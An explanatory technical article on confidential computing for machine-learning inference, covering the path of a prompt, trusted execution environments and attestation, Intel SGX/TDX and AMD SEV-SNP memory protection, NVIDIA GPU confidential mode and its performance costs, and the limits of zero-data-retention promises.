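# Confidential computing for machine-learning inference: what current offerings protect and what they leave exposed

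## What does confidential computing add to ordinary encryption, and whom is it meant to keep out?

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on someone else's computer while preventing that computer's owner from reading the program's data. The processor shields the program's memory from the rest of the machine. It also signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, which a remote customer can check before sending any data. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make chips with these features. The features have become important for machine-learning inference (running a trained model to get an answer) because people now give language models their source code, business plans and medical records. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple, Google and Meta as having such systems in production. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing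 one, according to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

Engineers commonly sort data into three states: in transit across a network, at rest on a disk, and in use in memory while a processor works on it. Ordinary encryption protects the first two well. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, for example, lists TLS 1.2 or higher, the protocol that secures web connections, for traffic and the AES-256 cipher for storage. Neither protects data in use, because the processor needs the actual numbers to multiply them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, starts from the fact that inference requires full access to the prompt, the answer and the model's parameters. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi's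 *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. Confidential computing instead leaves the data readable during processing, but is meant to confine it to a small, closed environment that can be checked.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's history into an application that reaches its model through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to many model providers. The doctor's device opens a TLS connection, which hides the text from the local network and the internet carriers. But the server at the other end of the connection decrypts the message, and that server belongs to the gateway. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the gateway then checks who is calling, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The whole prompt and the whole answer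 are readable inside the gateway while it handles the request, even when it is working normally and no one has broken in.

A party that can read a message in this position can also rewrite it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers, in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls (instructions that the user's software would then carry out) and 18 abused credentials passing through them.

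The provider's front end decrypts the request, sometimes on machines that belong to another company. According to OpenAI's documentation as of November 2026, OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service to end the TLS connection for requests to its US and European regional addresses. An application server then splits the text into tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates, and passes them to an inference server. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* identifies these two servers as the places where the company has to handle a prompt unencrypted.

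On the inference server, the prompt enters main memory and then crosses a PCIe link (the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards) into the memory of a graphics chip, or GPU. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take the same route when the server loads them. In ordinary inference, all of this data is plaintext in the host's memory and on the interconnect (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The host's operating system can read it, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines) and a person with the right equipment and access to the room.

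The GPU also builds up a KV cache, a set of intermediate values that spares the model from reprocessing the earlier text for every new token. A leak of the cache should be treated as a leak of the prompt, even though the cached numbers mean nothing to a human reader. The cache's entries correspond one by one to the input tokens, and *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three attacks that reconstruct the user's text from them, with the inference provider as the attacker. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, counts five separate publications that reached the same conclusion about leakage from the cache.

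The answer travels back through the same machines, each of which decrypts it and encrypts it again. By default OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and its prompt caching may leave encrypted KV data on storage inside the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Encryption at rest protects this stored data from someone who steals a disk, but not from anyone who holds the key.

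### What the hardware adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or changing its data and from changing its code. An enclave is a TEE that holds a single program or a small, stripped-down machine. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system.

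Confidential VMs are the most common form, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), because customers can move existing software into them without rewriting it. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. In a confidential VM, the TCB includes a full operating system and every utility that runs on it.

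A remote user needs a way to verify isolation, since a dishonest operator could falsely claim to provide it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE, which changes if they do. Attestation is a report, signed by a key held in the hardware, that identifies for a remote client which measurement is running on which chip. The Consortium includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing. A company that uses confidential VMs but never checks their reports gains some protection from the host, but it does not meet that definition, because it could unknowingly send data to a machine with the protection switched off. A measurement covers only what someone chose to hash. If only the VM image is hashed, machines running different applications can produce the same measurement.

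The doctor's device can now check the attestation and then encrypt the prompt to a key that exists only inside the TEE. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes this arrangement for the company's own encrypted service, in which the load balancer and the network carry only ciphertext. A gateway can likewise forward the request as ciphertext. On the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's TDX protects the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends that protection to the PCIe link, GPU memory and the links between GPUs.

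Where a prompt is decrypted matters as much as whether the service uses a TEE. If the provider's ordinary front end decrypts the prompt before forwarding it to a TEE, the provider can read it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that re-encrypting the text before it enters the TEE would then be pointless. A service can therefore truthfully advertise that it runs on confidential hardware while the company can read users' prompts as easily as before.

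### The parties and their separate aims

The assets along this path are the prompt, the answer, the KV cache and the weights. The table shows who can ordinarily access them and what a system with encryption all the way into the TEE is supposed to change.

| Party | Ordinary access | Intended position under confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own prompts and answers | Can check the software before sending; never receives the weights |
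| Gateway | Prompts and answers in full | Carries ciphertext |
| Model provider | All four assets | Keeps its weights but cannot read prompts, provided the code inside the TEE does not pass them out |
| Cloud operator | Everything in the memory of its servers | Sees ciphertext, sizes and timing |
| Other tenants on the server | Nothing, unless the hypervisor's isolation fails | Face a hardware barrier as well |
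| Outside attacker | Whatever the party it has broken into can read | Meets the same barrier as that party |
| Chip maker | Nothing in normal operation | Stays trusted, because its keys vouch for the attestation |

One company often fills several of these roles. A provider with its own data centres is also the cloud operator, while a provider that rents servers has to guard against the company that operates them. To cover both cases, Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a threat model in which the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, and the user, the model owner and the service provider each assume that the other two might steal from them.

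Confidential computing can hide prompts from the model provider, hide model weights from the cloud company, or do both. A provider of openly published models has no weights to hide, so it can concentrate on its users' privacy. Another company might rent servers, let its front end read every prompt, and use TEEs only to stop the cloud company from copying its model. Protecting the weights then depends on where the decryption key is kept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the model owner keeps the key in the cloud company's own key-management service, the cloud company could in principle bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights.

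Anthropic's sketch of its own design, which the company presents as early research and not as a product, serves one of the two aims much better than the other. A small trusted program called a loader decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. The loader accepts only code that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers have reviewed it. This is a sensible defence against an intruder who has broken into the rest of the company's systems and wants the weights. It does much less for a user who is worried about Anthropic itself, because Anthropic controls both the review and the signing. The company says it is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and hold their own keys, which would address that worry.

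The aims conflict over the code inside the TEE. A user who wants proof of privacy needs to know what that code does with a prompt, while the model owner wants to disclose as little as possible about how the model works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a generic loader that contains no secrets and receives the model's architecture and weights in encrypted form, so that its source code can be open to inspection. If only the model owner and the service provider can see the source, the user still has to trust them, so the privacy aim calls for open source. Even then, whichever party compiles the program could alter it undetected unless the others can rebuild it and get an identical result. How well the compromise works in practice probably depends on how much of a company's proprietary serving code can stay out of the loader.

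Monitoring also causes friction, because users with sensitive data generally want fewer programs reading their text and fewer logs. Anthropic mentions possible future safeguards, such as requiring a prompt to pass a safety classifier before the loader runs inference, and the classifier would have to read the prompt to judge it.

### Policy promises and technical restrictions

Many business customers already have a different protection called zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes this promise to eligible customers, except for images that the company's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

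The promise not to keep prompts is valuable because a later breach cannot expose a prompt that nobody kept, and a court cannot order a company to hand it over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times.

But zero-data-retention (ZDR) terms vary and change. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after written notice. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed 30-day retention on business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenRouter, a large gateway, lists a Google rule, in force since 18 October 2026, that lets Google keep prompts for up to 90 days if its safety classifiers flag them. OpenRouter also does not count holding prompts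 in an in-memory cache as retention. Two services labelled ZDR may therefore promise different things, and the customer has little means of checking either. When a customer connects a private deployment to OpenRouter and declares it ZDR, OpenRouter routes requests based on that declaration without verifying what the company behind the deployment does.

ZDR also leaves the prompt readable during processing, when an employee who ignores the policy or an intruder with an administrator's password can copy it. A TEE is meant to stop both with technical controls instead of relying on a contract.

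However, the hardware does not enforce a retention policy. A program inside a TEE can write every prompt to a log if its developers built it that way. The technical guarantee requires isolation, code that does not keep or send out the text, and a client that verifies this code before sending. Miller describes private inference as evidence that a provider is keeping its ZDR promise. Miller adds that a TEE helps only if somebody uses it, citing a breach in the autumn of 2026 in which the provider had left the server in a developer bypass mode. The contract still gives the customer somebody to sue, so there is little reason to treat the contract and the technical guarantee as substitutes.

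### What lies outside the protection

In its 2022 analysis, the Consortium aims to make reading a TEE from outside no longer an "economically or logically viable attack", but concedes that states and some academic institutions may judge viability differently. It excludes tampering during chip manufacture and invasive physical attacks, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope. It covers simpler physical attacks, such as monitoring a bus or plugging a device into a port, but warns that protection against some kinds of attack varies by chip. The 2026 paper is more cautious and relies in part on the data centre's physical security. The assurance also assumes that attackers can't exploit side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or access patterns.

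No current TEE protects availability either, so the operator can still switch the server off or refuse to pass on a request.

Attackers can also still exploit flaws in the operating system or the model-serving program inside the TEE. Because measurements mostly describe the state at launch, a later break-in will not show up in the attestation. Miller reports that in November 2026 an intruder ran malicious code at the provider NEAR AI through a flaw in the serving software.

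Attestation can assure the doctor that the expected program produced the answer. This is useful because a dishonest operator might otherwise substitute a cheaper model or alter the output. Attestation does not show that the answer is correct, however, because a model that invents a drug dose on an ordinary server will also do so inside a TEE.

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, concluded that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to secure a whole system, and advised users to adopt it only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost of development. It leaves the most exposed in agents, programs in which a model searches the web, queries databases and calls other services on the user's behalf. Forough and colleagues stress that protection for inference does not automatically extend to those services. If the doctor's assistant looks up a drug interaction on an outside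 site, whatever it puts in the query leaves the TEE, and the site's operator can read it.

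## How do processors encrypt and isolate a running workload?

A processor with confidential-computing features encrypts a workload's data whenever the data leaves the chip for main memory, and it checks which software may access the data on the chip. The doctor's prompt is plaintext in the chip's registers and caches, where only the access checks keep the hypervisor from reading it. Encryption helps against a person who reads the memory modules directly, because the access checks can't stop that.

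Encryption alone provides confidentiality, which means that an outsider who reads the memory cannot understand it. It does not provide integrity, which means that the workload never unknowingly uses memory that someone else has changed, or freshness, which means that it never unknowingly uses an old copy of its own memory. Without freshness, if a program records in memory that it has withdrawn a user's access, an attacker who saved the earlier ciphertext can restore the access by writing that ciphertext back, without the key.

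### Intel SGX

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. A developer places the sensitive part of a program in an enclave, and the processor reserves a region of memory for all enclaves. The operating system chooses which pages (blocks of memory, usually 4 KB) go to which enclave. The processor records each page's owner in a table that software cannot edit, and blocks any access that does not match the table. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an account by Intel engineers that first appeared in 2021, states that encryption does not help separate one enclave from another. All enclaves share one encryption key, which protects their data only when it is outside the chip.

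The original SGX hardware provided confidentiality, integrity and freshness, even against someone tampering with the memory modules. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes a unit attached to the memory controller. Its keys are random, change at every boot and never leave the chip. The unit works on cache lines, the 64-byte blocks that the processor exchanges with memory. Each line has a counter that increases with every write. Because the encryption depends on the address and the counter, writing the same value twice produces different ciphertexts. The unit also computes a 56-bit authentication tag, a keyed checksum over the ciphertext, address and counter, which reveals any change to the line.

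The counters sit in main memory, where an attacker could roll them back together with the data. The unit therefore protects each group of eight counters with a tag that depends on another counter one level up. These levels form a tree whose top level is stored in 4 KB on the chip, out of the attacker's reach, so an old copy fails a check. After a failed check, the unit withholds the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine hangs until someone reboots it. Gueron estimates that an attacker guessing tags at random, with one reboot per millisecond, would need about two million years on average to succeed.

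### Why servers gave up replay protection

The tree takes up memory and slows reads. In a reserved region of 128 MB, counters, tags and gaps took up 32 MB and left 96 MB for programs. A read could require six cache lines from memory instead of one, although a small cache of recent counters often reduced that number. Gueron measured a slowdown of 2.2% to 14% on ten inputs to a benchmark program, with an average of 5.5%. The program fitted entirely into the reserved region, so these figures don't include the time needed to move pages in and out of it.

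A server that runs language models needs thousands of times more memory. At the same ratio, a protected region of 1 TB would lose about 256 GB to bookkeeping. Adding storage on the chip enlarges the region only in proportion to the storage added. Each extra level of the tree makes the region eight times larger but adds another memory access. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the tree from its server version of SGX for these reasons, which reduced the slowdown to a small encryption delay. *TEE.fail* reports that capacity rose from 512 MB to 1 TB.

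Intel replaced the tree with a check that adds much less overhead and protects against attacks from software. Server memory modules have spare storage for error-correction codes (ECC), and the processor uses one bit of it to mark each line that an enclave has written. If other software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that other software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. Firmware also checks at boot that no two addresses in the protected region map to the same physical location.

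None of this stops an attacker who can write directly to the memory modules, because they can also set the marker bit. Johnson and colleagues state that server SGX offers no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks, and that it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext at a single point in time.

The loss of replay protection may not be permanent. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes a design that restores it at server scale by letting the processor use data while the check is still running. The paper reports that the design is 10% faster than the nearest alternative, but it is still a research proposal, and no chip on sale includes it.

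### Deterministic encryption

Without a counter, the encryption can depend only on the key, the data and the address. Intel's server chips use a standard method called AES-XTS, and AMD's use a construction of the same form:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is a 16-byte block of plaintext and C is the ciphertext written to memory. E is AES encryption under the workload's secret key. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. T, the tweak, is a 16-byte value that the hardware derives from the block's physical address. To decrypt, the hardware XORs C with T, reverses the AES step and XORs the result with T again.

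The tweak makes identical data encrypt differently at different addresses. But it does not change over time, so the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. As a toy example with four-bit blocks, suppose that E turns 0101 into 1110, 0100 into 1001 and 1100 into 0001, and that the tweak is 0011 at address A and 1010 at address B.

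| Write | P | T | P ⊕ T | E(P ⊕ T) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 0110 to address A | 0110 | 0011 | 0101 | 1110 | 1101 |
| Value 0110 to address A again | 0110 | 0011 | 0101 | 1110 | 1101 |
| Value 0111 to address A | 0111 | 0011 | 0100 | 1001 | 1010 |
| Value 0110 to address B | 0110 | 1010 | 1100 | 0001 | 1011 |

An observer who sees 1101 twice at address A learns that the value did not change, without knowing the key or the value. From the third write, the observer learns that the value changed. AMD's guidance for developers (2022) adds that an observer who knows when a program stored zero can note the ciphertext and recognise zero whenever that ciphertext reappears at the same address. AMD has mixed a random value from each boot into the tweak since its second generation of EPYC server processors, but that value stays the same until the next boot.

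How much this reveals depends on the program. A full 16-byte secret has too many possible values for an observer to catalogue. But if one byte of a secret falls into a block whose other 15 bytes never change, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts. One remedy AMD suggests is storing an 8-byte secret next to an 8-byte counter that advances at every write. This software change gives selected data some of the protection that early SGX hardware gave all the memory it encrypted.

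### Intel TDX

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how the first version works. The TDX Module, a program signed by Intel, sits between the hypervisor and the confidential VM and runs in a processor mode unavailable to the hypervisor. To start a VM, the hypervisor picks an unused key number, and the module has the processor generate a random key for it. The key stays inside the memory controllers' encryption engines. Software handles only the key number, which is stored in the upper bits of each memory address.

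The hypervisor still manages the server's memory, so it also proposes which physical pages the VM should get. The module checks in its own table that no other confidential VM owns each page, then adds the page to an address map it keeps in encrypted memory. The VM must accept the page before using it.

The hypervisor cannot read the page that holds the doctor's prompt. If it uses the VM's key number, the processor raises an exception. If it uses an ordinary address, it gets zeros instead of the ciphertext. It also cannot redirect the VM to a different page by itself, because only the module can edit the map for private memory.

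The hypervisor can still overwrite the page, but doing so clears an ownership bit in the ECC storage. When the VM next reads the damaged line, the processor flags it, and the module can shut the VM down before it uses the false data. Intel calls this check logical integrity. A second option, cryptographic integrity, adds a 28-bit authentication tag to every line, which can also detect changes made directly in the memory modules. The tag covers the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, but no counter, so someone with physical access could restore an old line with its old tag and the check would pass. Cheng and colleagues accordingly list no defence against physical rollback.

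### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD reached a similar result in three steps. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) began encrypting the memory of virtual machines (VMs) in 2016, and a 2017 extension encrypted their processor registers whenever control passed to the hypervisor. Secure Nested Paging (SNP) added integrity, which AMD (2020) defines to mean that a VM reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote or an error.

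The AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip, manages the encryption keys. Each VM has its own random keys, held in the memory controllers, where software cannot access them. The VM itself marks each memory page as private or shared, and the hardware encrypts the private pages with that VM's keys.

The Reverse Map Table records the owner of each page of memory. The hypervisor assigns a page to a VM with an instruction that creates an entry identifying the VM and the address at which the page should appear. The VM must then validate the page with another instruction that only it can use. From then on, the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to the page.

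Remapping is a subtler attack. Suppose the VM has validated physical page X at its own address A. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same address and edits the ordinary address tables so that A leads to Y. Y's new entry starts out unvalidated, so the VM's next access causes an exception. Because the VM has already validated address A, it can recognise the exception as a sign of attack and stop. This defence relies partly on the VM's operating system, which must never validate the same address twice. It also requires the table that records validation to be initialised correctly, and *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) reports a flaw in that step.

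AMD handles reads differently from TDX. It originally let the hypervisor read private pages because the hypervisor would see only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, so a hypervisor could see when values repeated without any special equipment. AMD later added ciphertext hiding, which gives the hypervisor a constant value in place of the ciphertext. AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin (2026) lists it as a feature of Zen 5 processors. The Linux patch *Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding support* (Kalra, 2025) leaves it off by default, so a cloud company with Zen 5 processors may not have enabled it. Ciphertext hiding also applies only to reads through the processor. Chuang and colleagues still recovered keys from a Zen 5 machine by watching the memory bus.

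The designs differ most in what they offer against someone with physical access to the memory:

| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX | Yes; new ciphertext at every write | Against software and physical tampering | Against software and physical replay |
| Server SGX | Yes, but repeated values show on the memory bus | Against software only | Against software only |
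| TDX, logical integrity | Same as server SGX | Against software only | Against software only |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Same as server SGX | Against software and physical tampering | Against software only |
| SEV-SNP | Same as server SGX; the hypervisor also sees repeats unless ciphertext hiding is on | Against software only | Against software only |

Even early SGX did not conceal which addresses a program wrote to, or when.

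### Arm CCA and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divides a machine into four worlds. Ordinary software runs in the Normal world, and confidential VMs run in the Realm world. The Secure world belongs to TrustZone, Arm's older isolation system. The Root world is the most privileged, and a small monitor there controls a table that assigns each page of memory to a world. The hypervisor cannot edit this table, much as it cannot edit AMD's. Forough and colleagues note that CCA is limited to newer Arm platforms, while TrustZone remains widely used in mobile devices.

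Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), rely on the hypervisor to enforce isolation, whereas Intel and AMD treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker. A customer splits off some of the processors and memory of its own virtual machine, and the AWS hypervisor isolates them from the rest. The enclave has no disk and no outside network connection, only a local channel to the virtual machine it came from. Separate cards designed by AWS handle the server's storage and networking. The enclave can keep out the customer's own administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the virtual machine. Protection from AWS itself, however, depends on AWS having built and run the hypervisor and cards correctly.

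### What the host still controls

A cloud company has to share each server among customers and stop VMs that misbehave, so Intel and AMD leave the hypervisor in charge of resources. It decides how much memory and how many processor cores a confidential VM gets, and when the VM runs. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control, but does not guarantee a minimum running time for the VM.

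The hypervisor can also interrupt the VM at any point, although the hardware protects the VM's registers during the switch. *SEV SNP*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, lists page faults among the side channels that SEV-SNP does not close. An operator can use these faults to learn something about a program from the order in which it accesses its memory pages.

The hypervisor can also send the VM interrupts that real hardware would never produce, such as an invalid-instruction error after a simple addition, and an operating system written for ordinary hardware may react badly to them. SEV-SNP has an optional mode that limits the hypervisor to a single kind of signal, which tells the VM to check a queue for messages. The hypervisor can misreport what the processor supports too. If it understates the space needed to save the registers, the VM may reserve too little memory and overwrite neighbouring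 data. AMD's Secure Processor can check such reports on request.

Input and output pass through shared memory that the VM's key does not protect. The host carries every network packet and disk block and can read, change, delay or drop them. The VM therefore needs TLS for its network traffic and encryption for its disk, and must treat all input as potentially hostile. Cheng and colleagues note that Linux therefore allows only a limited set of hardened device drivers inside a TDX VM. The first version of TDX treats a GPU as an untrusted device that cannot read the VM's private memory, so the prompt must be copied out of that memory before the GPU can process it.

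## How is the protection extended to graphics chips, and what does it cost in speed?

NVIDIA extends the protection with a confidential mode in the GPU, which works with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. The mode first appeared in the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and continues in Blackwell (B200 and B300) and Rubin. A GPU in this mode calculates at almost normal speed, but transfers between it and the processor become much slower. Depending on the model and the software, a service can lose from about 1% to more than a third of its throughput.

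NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so much of what outsiders know comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), by Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. They drew on patents, talks and forum posts, then modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to record its exchanges with an H100. They also intercepted the calls that NVIDIA's closed software made to OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Where they could not observe a component, they labelled their account as speculation.

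### From start-up to shutdown

The server's operator switches on confidential mode, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Its small internal processors start in a fixed order, and each checks the next. On the H100, a boot processor checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip. The GSP then checks and starts SEC2, a processor designed for confidential mode. These checks stop an attacker from loading altered firmware, but they do not show that the signed firmware is free of flaws or up to date.

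Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM opens an authenticated session with the GSP using SPDM, an industry standard for securing connections to devices. The two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets them agree on a secret over a connection that others can watch. From this secret they derive 44 separate keys, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a conference presentation of the same research. Data travelling to the GPU and data travelling back use different keys, as do the driver's traffic and the application's. Under NVIDIA's procedure, programs may run on the GPU only after software in the VM has checked a signed report of the GPU's firmware and settings.

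The doctor's prompt can now move to the GPU through a bounce buffer, which is memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all access. The driver encrypts the prompt inside the VM's private memory and copies the ciphertext into the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory. The answer returns by the same steps in reverse.

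AES-GCM, the method used to encrypt the link, avoids the repeated ciphertexts that weaken encryption of the processor's main memory. It uses a new 96-bit starting value for each message, so the same prompt sent twice produces different ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each side also keeps its own count of messages. If an attacker resends an old message, it no longer matches the receiver's count and the check fails.

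The processor does much of this work. Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls in a confidential VM while a B200 sent it 8.25 GiB of data. Each call handled about 517 KB, which matches the size of the bounce buffer.

A host can normally read and write a GPU's control registers and memory through windows in its own address space. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU hides most of the registers and blocks access to the protected region, which can make up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Once a compute unit has used protected memory, the hardware also stops it from accessing memory outside that region, so it cannot copy a prompt to where the host could read it. NVIDIA disables the debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. It also disables performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A separate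 developer mode turns the counters back on and keeps the encryption running.

At shutdown, the GPU has to erase what it holds, because the hypervisor can detach it from one VM and assign it to another. SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again. While a VM is running, SEC2 also wipes pages that the driver frees. The driver signs these wiping commands, so the host cannot alter them.

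### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register window in both ordinary and confidential mode. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document these registers, so the researchers could not tell what they reveal or why they stay open, and asked the company to explain.

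The bounce buffer also exposes the labels around the driver's commands to the GSP, including sequence numbers, queue positions and the number of parts in each command. The driver encrypts only the contents. An observer can often identify the type of a command that has more than one part. The host can find the labels easily because the table that lists their locations begins with its own address, so an attacker can scan memory page by page for a page that contains its own address.

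Timing is also visible. The researchers timed 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GSP and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the host can read or falsify the signals SEC2 sends to report finished work. The researchers saw no reason for this gap and reported it to NVIDIA with their other findings.

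These experiments show that an operator can follow the GPU's activity, and a determined operator might combine these traces with other signals, but none of the experiments recovered a prompt or any model weights. The parts that the researchers could not examine are harder to judge. They do not know how SEC2 receives its firmware. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 signs the GPU's report, but according to a company presentation, the boot processor does. The closed driver that launches calculations on the GPU also handles the most sensitive steps internally, so the account of how it protects them is informed guesswork.

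### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

An AI chip's main memory is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same sealed package as the GPU. If HBM holds unencrypted data, someone who managed to open the package and probe the connections inside could read the prompt, the KV cache and the weights.

The sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that it is. Gu and colleagues state that the H100 does not encrypt its memory while running and relies only on the firewall, because NVIDIA considers an attack on the opened package too impractical to defend against. Nertney and Mandakolathur are ambiguous at one point, where they mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories".

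For Hopper, the account by Gu and colleagues is more convincing because they examined the mechanism, whereas Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantees as given. The rest of NVIDIA's paper also supports Gu and colleagues. In it, Nertney and Mandakolathur place the encryption where data enters and leaves the GPU, describe data as decrypted once it reaches protected memory, and exclude sophisticated physical attacks. The ambiguous phrase about keys could refer to the keys used for transfers.

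The same is very likely true of Blackwell, since NVIDIA's paper describes both generations in the same terms. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also treats the B300's memory as isolated and not encrypted, but it relies on the H100 research for this. It is unclear whether the same holds for Rubin, because NVIDIA promises protection for its memory and registers on the product page (as of December 2026) but does not explain the method. Until it does, a cautious customer should assume that the data in a GPU's memory is plaintext.

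A device on the PCIe link would therefore capture only ciphertext, while an attacker inside the package could read everything. Such an attack is harder to dismiss as impractical on the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that also offers confidential mode, because its GDDR7 memory chips sit on the circuit board outside the GPU package. An attacker would not have to open the package to reach their connections.

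### Links between GPUs and direct access to memory

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. Hopper does not encrypt this traffic. Its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, instead assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the switches between them to a single confidential VM, so no other customer shares the links. Someone who could tap the links would still see the data in plaintext. NVIDIA made this mode generally available with CUDA 12.8.

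Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware. The feature arrived some time after the chips did: in its release notes of August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed only single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell. A user later confirmed working eight-GPU B200 systems in a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

On a B300 server, a cloud company can also divide the eight GPUs among several confidential VMs, in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two VMs at once with two GPUs each, and each VM saw only its own pair. Within a pair, data moved at 510 GB/s. But the host runs the program that sets up the groups and the routes between them, and the customer cannot yet verify that program or the routes through attestation.

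Rubin extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 system as having a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

The connection between processor and GPU has changed less. A standard called TDISP would let a confidential VM allow a GPU it has verified to read its private memory directly. Hardware at both ends would encrypt the PCIe link, removing the need for the bounce buffer and software encryption. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. NVIDIA's 2025 paper describes it in one place as an option for Blackwell and in another as a future option. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA did not yet support it, and Asad and Grunseid could not use it on their B200 server in June 2026.

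| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Isolated, not encrypted | Very likely the same | Protected by a method NVIDIA's product page does not explain |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted; one VM gets all eight GPUs | Encrypted; up to eight GPUs per VM | Protected across 72 GPUs |
| Transfers to and from the processor | Bounce buffer | Bounce buffer; direct access announced | Not explained on the product page |

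Confidential mode also hinders services that spread one model over several servers. A network card can normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data has to travel from the GPU to its server's processor, across to the other server's processor and then to the other GPU, passing through a bounce buffer at each end. Some large services process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they must move the KV cache quickly between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder in confidential mode, but they did not measure it.

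### Accelerators from other makers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways to include an accelerator, meaning a GPU or another chip specialised for AI, in a confidential system. One is native support, in which the accelerator can isolate its own memory, decrypt incoming data and attest to its state. NVIDIA's design works this way, but it also needs a TEE on the processor because the processor handles the plaintext before encrypting it for the GPU. An accelerator could instead hold the only decryption key, in which case the processor would only forward ciphertext and would not need a TEE.

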